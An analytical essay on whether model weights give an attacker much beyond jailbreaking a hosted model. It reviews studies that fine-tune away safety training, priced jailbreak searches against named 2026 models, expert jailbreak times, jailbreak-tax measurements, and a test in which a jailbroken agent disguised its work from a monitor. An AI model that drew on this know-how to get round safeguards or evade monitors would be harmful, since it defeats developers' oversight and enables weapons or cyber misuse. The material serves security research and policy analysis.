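# How Much Model Weights Add for an Attacker Who Can Already Jailbreak the Model

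## What is being compared, and how does the sceptical argument run?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, software runs an enormous set of examples through the model and adjusts these numbers until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Everything the trained model can do, such as translating a letter or writing a program, depends on them. A copy of the weights is a very large but otherwise ordinary computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

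Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a chatbot or connect their own software to a model on its developer's servers, and the developer decides what the model will help with. Someone who wants harmful help can try to jailbreak the hosted model, which means tricking it into giving that help. Or they can get a copy of the weights through theft, a leak or, if the developer has published them, a download, and then run the model without the developer's restrictions. People disagree about how much having the weights helps someone who can already jailbreak the hosted model.

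### Where the safeguards sit

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the provider's servers and receive the model's output, while the weights stay on those servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places API access partway along a scale that starts with models no outsider can use. Chat applications come next, then APIs, then APIs that also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further along the scale.

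A hosted model has safeguards in two places. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and those same weights store the model's knowledge. The rest are outside the model, such as filters that check prompts and answers, logs of who asked what, identity checks and account bans. The provider can also change or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

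The safeguards around a hosted model run on someone else's servers, so they are absent for an attacker who holds the weights. Even where a developer publishes filters alongside an open-weight model, Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Trained refusals usually take only a little more work, because the holder has to fine-tune them away. Jeffrey Ladish, whose group Palisade Research studies the offensive uses of AI, offered an explanation in an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. He said that safety training does not delete what the model learned from the internet but teaches the model not to say it, and that a modest amount of further training reverses this. His team's altered models would discuss dangerous subjects that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning examples, which suggests that the fine-tuning removed refusals rather than added knowledge.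 Ladish added that he had no good account of the mechanism.

The distinction between hosted models and weights is slightly blurred. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning API, but adds that doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. Having the weights also does not guarantee access to dangerous knowledge, because removing the refusals may reveal little if the developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data.

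### The 2023 exchange

The question came up in unusually plain form in October 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers post work in progress. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and Ladish (2023) reported that they had removed the refusals from the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered model refused 3. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the alteration had not made it less capable.

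These numbers measure the model's willingness to answer. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases of apology, which doesn't show whether an answer would have been useful. In the interview a few months later, Ladish said the altered model would answer any question but was "just not that smart". In *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, a workshop version of the accompanying paper, Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024) acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the risks from models of that time.

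The post also reported a small direct comparison of the two routes. On a different set of 520 harmful requests, the researchers applied a simple jailbreak to the unaltered Llama 2 chat models, which still refused 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The altered models, given the same prompts, refused none. This result can be read either way, because the jailbreak left a sizeable gap but also got at least half of the available answers without any change to the models.

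In the comments, Jack Parker argued that somebody who wants a chatbot to write ransomware can trivially invent an innocent-sounding reason for wanting the code. Parker asked how much worse off the world would be if that person had a maliciously fine-tuned model instead of the ordinary public GPT-3.5, and answered, "It's not clear to me that it would be that much worse." Maybe the weights would save the attacker the small effort of inventing a reason.

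One of the post's authors replied that hosted chatbots could become very hard to trick because their owners can keep defending them, whereas anybody could always retrain a downloaded model. The reply also said that existing jailbreaks were brittle and sometimes garbled the question along with the refusal. It asked whether Parker had tried the innocent-story method on a request for help with anthrax or for a threat of mass violence, and suggested that a smarter model might see through the story.

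Parker partly conceded the case of anthrax, because it is difficult to ask about anthrax without naming it. Parker agreed that the method would probably fail for hate speech, but pointed out that nobody needs a language model to write hate speech. Parker also reported seeing one pretext that looked difficult to block without seriously damaging the model's usefulness. Another commenter argued more bluntly that fine-tuning did nothing a simple jailbreak did not, and that in any case models could only repeat what a search engine would find faster.

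Parker thought publishing weights was reckless, favoured strong security around them, and expected the advantage of weights over pretexts to grow as models improved, so Parker was not the sceptic here. Parker asked because other people kept objecting: "why go to the effort to get the weights" when tricking the public model is so much easier? The thread was about GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now old models, and neither side had much data. But people still raise the objection, so it deserves a careful statement.

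### The argument and the replies to it

Written out, the sceptical case has three premises:

1. Weights cannot give an attacker more than the model's own ability.
2. Physical and practical obstacles, such as materials, equipment, hands-on skill and the target's defences, bind the attacker whichever way they reach the model.
3. A determined person can jailbreak the hosted model.

Therefore, the extra risk from weights is small.

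If a jailbreak cheaply and reliably gave an attacker everything the model can do, without anyone noticing, the premises about the limit on ability and the availability of jailbreaks would be enough for the conclusion. The premise about other obstacles, such as the need for laboratories and equipment, is a fallback. With it, the sceptic can argue that even if a jailbroken model is somewhat worse than an unrestricted one, the difference will lead to little additional harm because other obstacles will still stop the attacker. A critic therefore has to show both that jailbreaks are imperfect and that the lost help affected the outcome.

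Each premise is also vaguer than it looks. "The model's own ability" could mean what the model does with its refusals removed, which is roughly what Lermen and Ladish measured, or what a skilled team can get out of the weights by training them further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, argue that a risk assessment of an open-weight model has to use the second meaning. Under that meaning, the model's ability still limits what an attacker can get from it, but the hosted model may perform well below that limit.

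How much the obstacles hinder an attacker depends on the kind of harm. A biological attacker has to make something in the physical world. Ladish told Filan that in hacking, knowledge is "the whole thing" because all of it happens on computers, experiments are cheap and feedback comes quickly. Scepticism that is reasonable about biological attacks may therefore be badly misplaced about hacking.

It is hard to deny that a determined person can find a jailbreak. But the sceptical conclusion also requires that jailbreaks take little determination and money to find, work for many questions, and keep working for a long time.

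People who think weights do add a lot make five replies:

- Reliability: an altered model answers every time and at full strength, while a jailbreak may fail or spoil the answer.
- Scale: the holder can run as many copies as the hardware allows, with no usage limits and no account to lose.
- Customisation: the holder can train the model further for one particular harmful task.
- Secrecy: no provider sees the questions or the answers.
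- Permanence: nobody can patch, withdraw or switch off a copy.

Of the five points, only customisation directly challenges the claim that the hosted model and the copy have the same abilities. The other four start from the premise that this claim is true, and rest on the difference between having an ability briefly, through a jailbreak that happens to work, and having it permanently.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

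The dispute is about marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define this as the additional risk society faces because of open models, relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. Most later work uses their definition. To estimate marginal risk, they say, an analyst should name the threat and the attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then ask what the model adds. The analyst should then assess how easily new defences could counter the added risk and identify the assumptions behind the estimate.

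They checked seven studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. Their own two worked examples had different results, so a general verdict on "the risk of open weights" would have been wrong about one of them. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws, as of early 2024, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for sexualised fake images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models on a particular person and easily get round any guardrails.

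The marginal risk is R(weights) − R(baseline), where R is the expected harm under each kind of access. The definition does not specify the baseline. Suppose an attacker would succeed 6 per cent of the time with the weights of a leading model. This number and the others in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the attacker has otherwise | Chance of success | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
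| No AI and no web search | 1% | 5 points |
| Web search | 2% | 4 points |
| The best open-weight model | 4% | 2 points |
| A jailbroken leading model | 5% | 1 point |

All four answers are correct. An experiment comparing people who use an unguarded model with people who use a search engine would measure the four points, but it would be a mistake to credit them all to the weights, because this attacker could have gained three of them through a jailbreak. Ladish accepted web search as the right comparison for testing whether a model is dangerous at all, on the grounds that there is no real difference between an answer that takes five seconds on Google and one that takes two seconds with Llama. But for someone choosing between stealing weights and jailbreaking a chatbot, the relevant baseline is the best option already open to them, which here is the last row.

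That row is also the least stable. If the provider improves its filters until a jailbroken model is worth only 3 per cent to this attacker, the open-weight model becomes the best alternative at 4 per cent, and the leading model's weights add two points instead of one, even though the weights themselves haven't changed. The sceptical argument is strong because the hosted model's safeguards are weak, and every improvement in them makes a stolen copy relatively more attractive. Kapoor and colleagues made the related point that nobody should assume a closed release is safer, and that an analyst has to examine how well the API's defences work. Published weights can also make the hosted competitor easier to jailbreak, because attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues note.

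The US telecommunications agency NTIA used the same framework in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than each of three others: the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from smaller AI models and other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA concluded at the time that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

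Comparing a model with weights already in circulation can mislead, and NTIA recognised part of the problem. One unsafe model's existence does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable next to the last. If the baseline moves up with every release, the comparison never measures the total increase.

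### Open-weight models as a stand-in for stolen ones

Nearly all the evidence on what people can do with weights comes from models whose developers released the weights, because researchers can download these models, strip their refusals, train them further and publish the results, which they can't do with a model a company keeps private. Thefts provide no public evidence either, since Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. NTIA observed that most research on open models examines those already released, so it gives only limited evidence of what the next ones will do.

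Theft and publication differ first in who ends up with the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's, and point out that one open release reaches all of them at once. A professional team can strip the safeguards and post the result, which an ordinary user can then download without any skill. A thief starts out as a single holder with good reasons to keep quiet, but the model may still spread. When Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, somebody leaked them within a couple of weeks, and anyone could then download them.

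The model itself is usually different too. Companies keep their best models closed, and Bengio and colleagues estimated that in early 2026 the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gives up some ability in return for freedom from safeguards, and for some purposes a jailbroken leading model might serve them better. A thief who takes the leading model's weights gets that freedom without giving up ability. Closed models also haven't been prepared for use outside the company's control. The developer of an open-weight model can at least filter its training data and test how it behaves after tampering before releasing it, while a closed model's protections may consist largely of systems that remain on the company's servers when the weights are stolen.

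The thief does have to pay for hardware. Lermen and Ladish spent $200 to alter a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, but Tse and colleagues expect the largest open-weight models of 2026 to require enough computing power and expertise to concentrate the danger among well-resourced actors. The same is presumably true of a stolen leading model. Still, Ladish contrasted stealing weights with the theft of the plans for the F-35 fighter jet. The plans helped, but they weren't enough to produce an aircraft because so much of the manufacturing know-how was never written down, whereas someone who steals weights can start using the model almost at once.

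Results from open-weight models therefore probably overstate how many people a theft would equip and understate how much each of them would gain.

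## How easy is it to jailbreak the best public models?

The sceptic assumes that a determined person can jailbreak the hosted model. By late 2026 several groups had measured how hard this is, and the difficulty varied widely with the company behind the model and the subject the attacker wanted help with. One team found reliable jailbreaks for two leading models at an average cost of under $300 each. It also ran 1,500 attacks against two other leading models and found none that worked reliably.

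### FAR.AI's price comparison

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four flagship models as they stood in mid-July 2026: xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and half were openly malicious.

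When the researchers simply asked, the models refused almost everything. With ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

The researchers then built jailbreaks out of 67 components, most of which they had adapted from public sources. These combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer (a specialist who attacks systems to test them) put together by hand. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain. An answer counted as a success only if automated graders judged it compliant and on topic, and found that it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. This is a much stricter test than searching for stock apologies, as Lermen and Ladish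 did with Llama 2.

Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 hand-picked attacks, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak in any domain for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or those companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. A jailbreak needed to pass in only one domain to count, and none of those found by random search passed in biology, so the announcement is wrong to describe $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain.

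Timm and colleagues also calculated a more realistic price. They assumed an attacker who tries random combinations one at a time, testing each on eight requests and the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The calculation gives near-duplicates less weight, since ten variations on one idea leave a model less exposed than ten different ideas. With this method, the price of jailbreaking Grok for cyber requests is $206 rather than $24.

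| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

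Surprisingly, random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, including the two that were otherwise easy to jailbreak. This is partly because all four providers concentrate their filters on biology. Each blocked at least 80 per cent of plain biological requests before the model generated anything, whereas Grok and Gemini blocked none of the cyber requests at that stage.

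But the grading may be part of the reason, so "no universal jailbreak in biology" is weaker evidence than it looks. When the team checked the automated graders against human reviewers, the graders had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent bar. Attacks could still clear the bar, since the hand-picked ones had included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, though none for Grok 4.5.

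### How to price something nobody found

The $14,200 figure is a floor on what an attacker should expect to pay to find a universal jailbreak by testing combinations at random. If a fraction p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that n random draws all fail is (1 − p)^n. With n = 1,000, this chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. So after 1,000 failures the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker drawing at random should therefore expect to test more than 330 to find one, and testing that many costs $14,200.

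The floor therefore depends on how long the researchers searched. If they had tried 10,000 random combinations and all had failed, the same calculation would have given a floor about ten times higher for the same model. And if no combination in the pool works, this search would fail no matter how much an attacker spent on it.

It is also a floor for only one way of searching, because the team deliberately left out attacks in which the attacker keeps adjusting the attempt in response to what the model does. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly that the team could have set a harder test. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant,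 but not whether they were correct.

### What experts can do with more time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has specialists develop custom jailbreaks for the systems it tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbreaks got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

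AISI found that jailbreaking a leading system on requests about biological misuse took roughly 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking one released six months earlier. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For the later one, experts spent more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

At $500 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $3,500, well below FAR.AI's $14,200 floor for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models are newer and may take an expert longer, but $14,200 is not necessarily the lowest cost of jailbreaking them. A skilled person who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts than a random search does.

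The effort also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said that a biological jailbreak took five hours and a jailbreak for other harmful content took ten minutes. He also said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But AISI found that attack times for open-weight models were short only in comparison with well-defended closed models. They were similar to the times for closed models from less careful companies, and for subjects that a company had not defended much. Weights therefore save an attacker little work where the hosted model has weak safeguards.

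AISI's experts found models much easier to jailbreak on topics outside biology, but the best-defended companies have since extended their filters to hacking. In FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every plain cyber request before the model produced any text, and GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked 81 per cent of the technical requests and 94 per cent of the openly malicious ones.

These filters can also be bypassed. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered access to it suspended because of a jailbreak. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a few known software flaws and write code demonstrating an attack on one of them. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government lifted the restrictions on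 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, and users regained access the next day. FAR.AI ran its test two weeks later, so its clean result for Fable 5 applies to the model just after Anthropic had fixed a weakness that outsiders found.

### The newest models

Flagship models from July are already behind the frontier. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that covers models released in November 2026. In its results, 1.4 per cent of individual jailbreak attempts got help with a chemical weapon from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

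Attackers can try again, so even low success rates can let them through. If every attempt had an independent 2.9 per cent chance, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. But attempts aren't independent, since an approach that has failed twenty times will probably fail again. A real project also needs more than one answer, and a jailbreak that works on one question is far from universal.

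In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio describes asking several versions of the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. Every version with OpenAI's full production safeguards refused all the requests, but an early version without the separate biological filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. The test used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure what a skilled attacker could get. It does show that a leading company's model can be close to release and still depend almost entirely on filters to block requests on a dangerous subject. Someone who stole the early version's weights would not have faced those filters, because they run separately on the company's servers.

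Other evidence from 2026 looks better for the sceptic. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88 per cent, and no model resisted completely. This is compatible with FAR.AI's results from the same month, because FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on three quarters of a domain, while a model that gives way only some of the time is still not fully resistant. An attacker with one narrow question needs much less than a universal jailbreak, so Cisco's result is more relevant to that attacker.

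The length of the conversation also affects which models look safe. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), an earlier Cisco study of closed models, found that the models ranked differently when attacks ran over several turns instead of one.

The other rankings are hard to combine. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, which use jailbreaks submitted by outside researchers and validated by 0DIN, also had Grok as the most frequently jailbroken family over six months, followed by Google's Flash models. But a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts a newer version, Grok 4.7 High, in third place with 93.31 points, compared with 98 for the leader. Either xAI has improved its safeguards a lot since July, or that ranking measures something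 different from FAR.AI's.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index of 56 models on 1 December. The index rewards a model for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is easy to misuse. Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models without any filters, reasonably assuming that a motivated attacker would run them that way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed method for comparing safeguards across models. For now, large differences, such as the one between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in July, are more reliable than any exact ranking.

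### Settling for the weakest model

Despite the good results for Claude and GPT, attackers can try several models and use whichever one they can jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reaches the same conclusion, but adds that each failed attempt on a hosted model gives the provider a chance to notice.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Low-skill attackers succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time in every domain, including biology. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. So in 2026 even an attacker interested in biology, where random search failed on all four flagship models, could jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead.

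But an attacker who switches to DeepSeek or Grok gets that model's ability, not the ability of the model that refused. Whether switching models is enough to support the sceptic's premise depends on how much the models differ in ability.

On hacking, open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones, and the gap is shrinking. AISI found that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. BB Arena, a small independent benchmark, tests whether models can find real weaknesses in 100 practice websites and interfaces. In its November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 fully solved 22, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each, a difference too small to be meaningful in a test of this size. However, the benchmark didn't include any version of Anthropic's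 Fable, so it doesn't measure the gap to Anthropic's strongest public model.

A lead of four to seven months can make a big difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, the best model can handle tasks about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as a model four to seven months behind can, or more if progress has sped up since. The same report described models that still struggled with AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had ever built. An attacker who settles for a model half a year behind could be giving up this sort of ability.

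So whether the premise holds depends on how capable a model the attacker needs. If Grok or DeepSeek can do the job, the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or steal its weights, and the sceptic is right that the theft would add little. If only the very best models can do the job, the attacker has to get past the safeguards that 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks failed to beat, or their successors, and the weights become much more attractive.

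The most capable models may not continue to have the strongest safeguards. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort a company puts into them. If a company with weak safeguards took the lead, attackers could easily jailbreak the best model available, and the premise would again hold in full.

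### Someone can, but can this attacker?

AISI's finding that every system has a universal jailbreak shows what experts can do. The sceptic assumes that a particular person who wants to cause harm can jailbreak the model, but that person may lack the skill. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop the jailbreak that took its own specialists seven hours.

In FAR.AI's tests, the red-teamer's experience made the weaker models much easier to jailbreak. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of those the red-teamer put together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proportions were about 2 and 46 per cent. None of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have taken more skill or persistence to jailbreak.

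Gray Swan also runs public contests with cash prizes for breaking models. In contests covering one group of 26 models, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, although the average was more than 1,200 attempts per person. If success were a matter of luck, practically everyone who made that many attempts would have succeeded at least once. Many of the others may have given up early, which would lower the share, but these were volunteers who had come specifically to break models.

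A universal jailbreak is reusable, so if one expert publishes or sells it, many novices who could never have found it themselves can use it. The jailbreaks used on the earlier system in AISI's comparison and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro were already public. For the later system in AISI's comparison, the experts had to invent a new one, which took seven hours. A group with its own specialist can do that work itself, but a novice has to wait for somebody else to share a jailbreak and then use it before the provider blocks it.

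## How much ability and reliability does a jailbreak cost the attacker?

A jailbroken model may give less accurate answers than a copy without safeguards would, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. A jailbreak can also be unreliable, because a model that answers the first request may refuse at the fortieth step of a long task. If either problem is severe, jailbreaking does not give an attacker everything the model can do.

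### Large losses on older models

Researchers measure the jailbreak tax by giving a model the same questions with and without the jailbreak and comparing the scores. This is difficult with harmful questions, because the guarded model refuses to answer them without the jailbreak, and only an expert can judge whether a weapon design is good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse school maths and multiple-choice biology questions, then applied eight types of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They got a comparison score by rewriting the same problems to be about unicorns and magic potions.

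The jailbreak tax is (B − J) / B, where B is the share of questions the model gets right when nothing makes it refuse, and J is the share the jailbroken model gets right out of those it answers. If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the tax is 25 per cent. J excludes questions the jailbroken model still refuses, so the tax measures how good the answers are, not how often the attacker gets one.

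The worst jailbreak cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by about 91 per cent, from 94 per cent correct to about 8. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. Jailbreaks that got answers equally often could differ enormously in the quality of those answers. This is a serious objection to the sceptic's view, because a jailbreak could get an answer every time and the answers could still be confident but wrong.

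An attacker can choose which jailbreak to use, so the smallest loss of accuracy matters more than the largest, and some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy. One of these was unreliable, though: in one test it got the model to answer fewer than a fifth of the biology questions. Retraining the model to answer again also left its accuracy largely intact, so anyone with the weights could avoid most of the loss.

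Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax fell as Llama models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. If that had held for later models, attackers would have a lasting reason to prefer the weights over a jailbreak.

### Small losses on newer ones

That did not hold in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The researchers work at Anthropic, and most of their jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers attacking real safeguards, while earlier studies relied mainly on academic attacks. They used five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each combination, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for whatever works best.

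On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7 per cent. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the jailbroken scores are averaged over all the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
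| WMDP (biology relevant to weapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology laboratory problems) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab procedures) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA work) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from CloningScenarios. Without that benchmark, its average loss is about 3.5 per cent. CloningScenarios has long questions that require several steps of planning, and it is one of the two benchmarks where Opus 4.6 gained most from reasoning before it answered. Across all the models, the loss from jailbreaks was 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which demands a lot of reasoning, and 12.0 per cent on WMDP, which is mostly recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this link between reasoning and larger losses as suggestive, because there are only five benchmarks and they differ in other ways too.

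The jailbreak tax probably shrank because stronger models are better at understanding a request despite the text a jailbreak adds. Jailbreaks that added more text usually reduced accuracy more, and the weaker models often couldn't work out what the question was. The choice of attacks may also explain the difference from the earlier result. Some of the worst losses in 2025 came from jailbreaks that substantially changed the request, and a better model can't recover information that is missing from it.

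The strongest attack in the set, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 per cent. It also got between 92 and 100 per cent of 25 harmful test prompts past Anthropic's filters, depending on the model. Versions of this attack that evaded the filters better did not reduce accuracy any further, so stronger filters may not force skilled attackers to use jailbreaks that weaken the model more. They are more likely to have that effect on less skilled attackers. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer got past the filters at all, and some of those that did reduced the model's ability by about a third.

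Multiple-choice science questions are only a stand-in for harmful work, since an attacker who wants to know why an experiment failed doesn't have a list of answers that includes the right one. Guessing also makes the loss look smaller than it is. WMDP has four options per question, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 25 per cent. Subtracting those 25 points from each score raises Haiku 4.5's loss on WMDP from 33 to 47 per cent, but Opus 4.6's only from 2.3 to 3.2 per cent. The strongest model's loss is therefore still small after this correction, although Zhu and colleagues still have to assume that losses on harmless questions match losses on harmful ones.

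On every benchmark, the average jailbroken score of Opus 4.6 was higher than the unjailbroken score of Sonnet 4.5, a model released only months earlier. For questions like these, an attacker who can get past the filters would do better to jailbreak the leading model than to download a slightly weaker one without safeguards.

### What happens when the model has to act

An attacker may want the model to carry out a task, not just answer a question. Zhu and colleagues ran a small test of this on 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which the model used tools and delegated parts of the work to other agents. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 scored 58.6 per cent without a jailbreak. With nine jailbreaks applied in turn, it lost an average of 40 per cent of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent. On the multiple-choice questions, Opus 4.6 lost 8 to 15 per cent.

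Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the 40 per cent could be too high or too low. Five of the jailbreaks could have escaped a monitor only if the agent had disguised its work in every turn. It did so in between 27.5 and 76.5 per cent of turns, depending on the jailbreak, and a real monitor would have caught much of the rest. Keeping up the disguise might have reduced the agent's ability further. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker would adapt them better. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much worse here than on the benchmarks, apparently because part of it interfered with the task instructions, a problem an attacker could probably fix.

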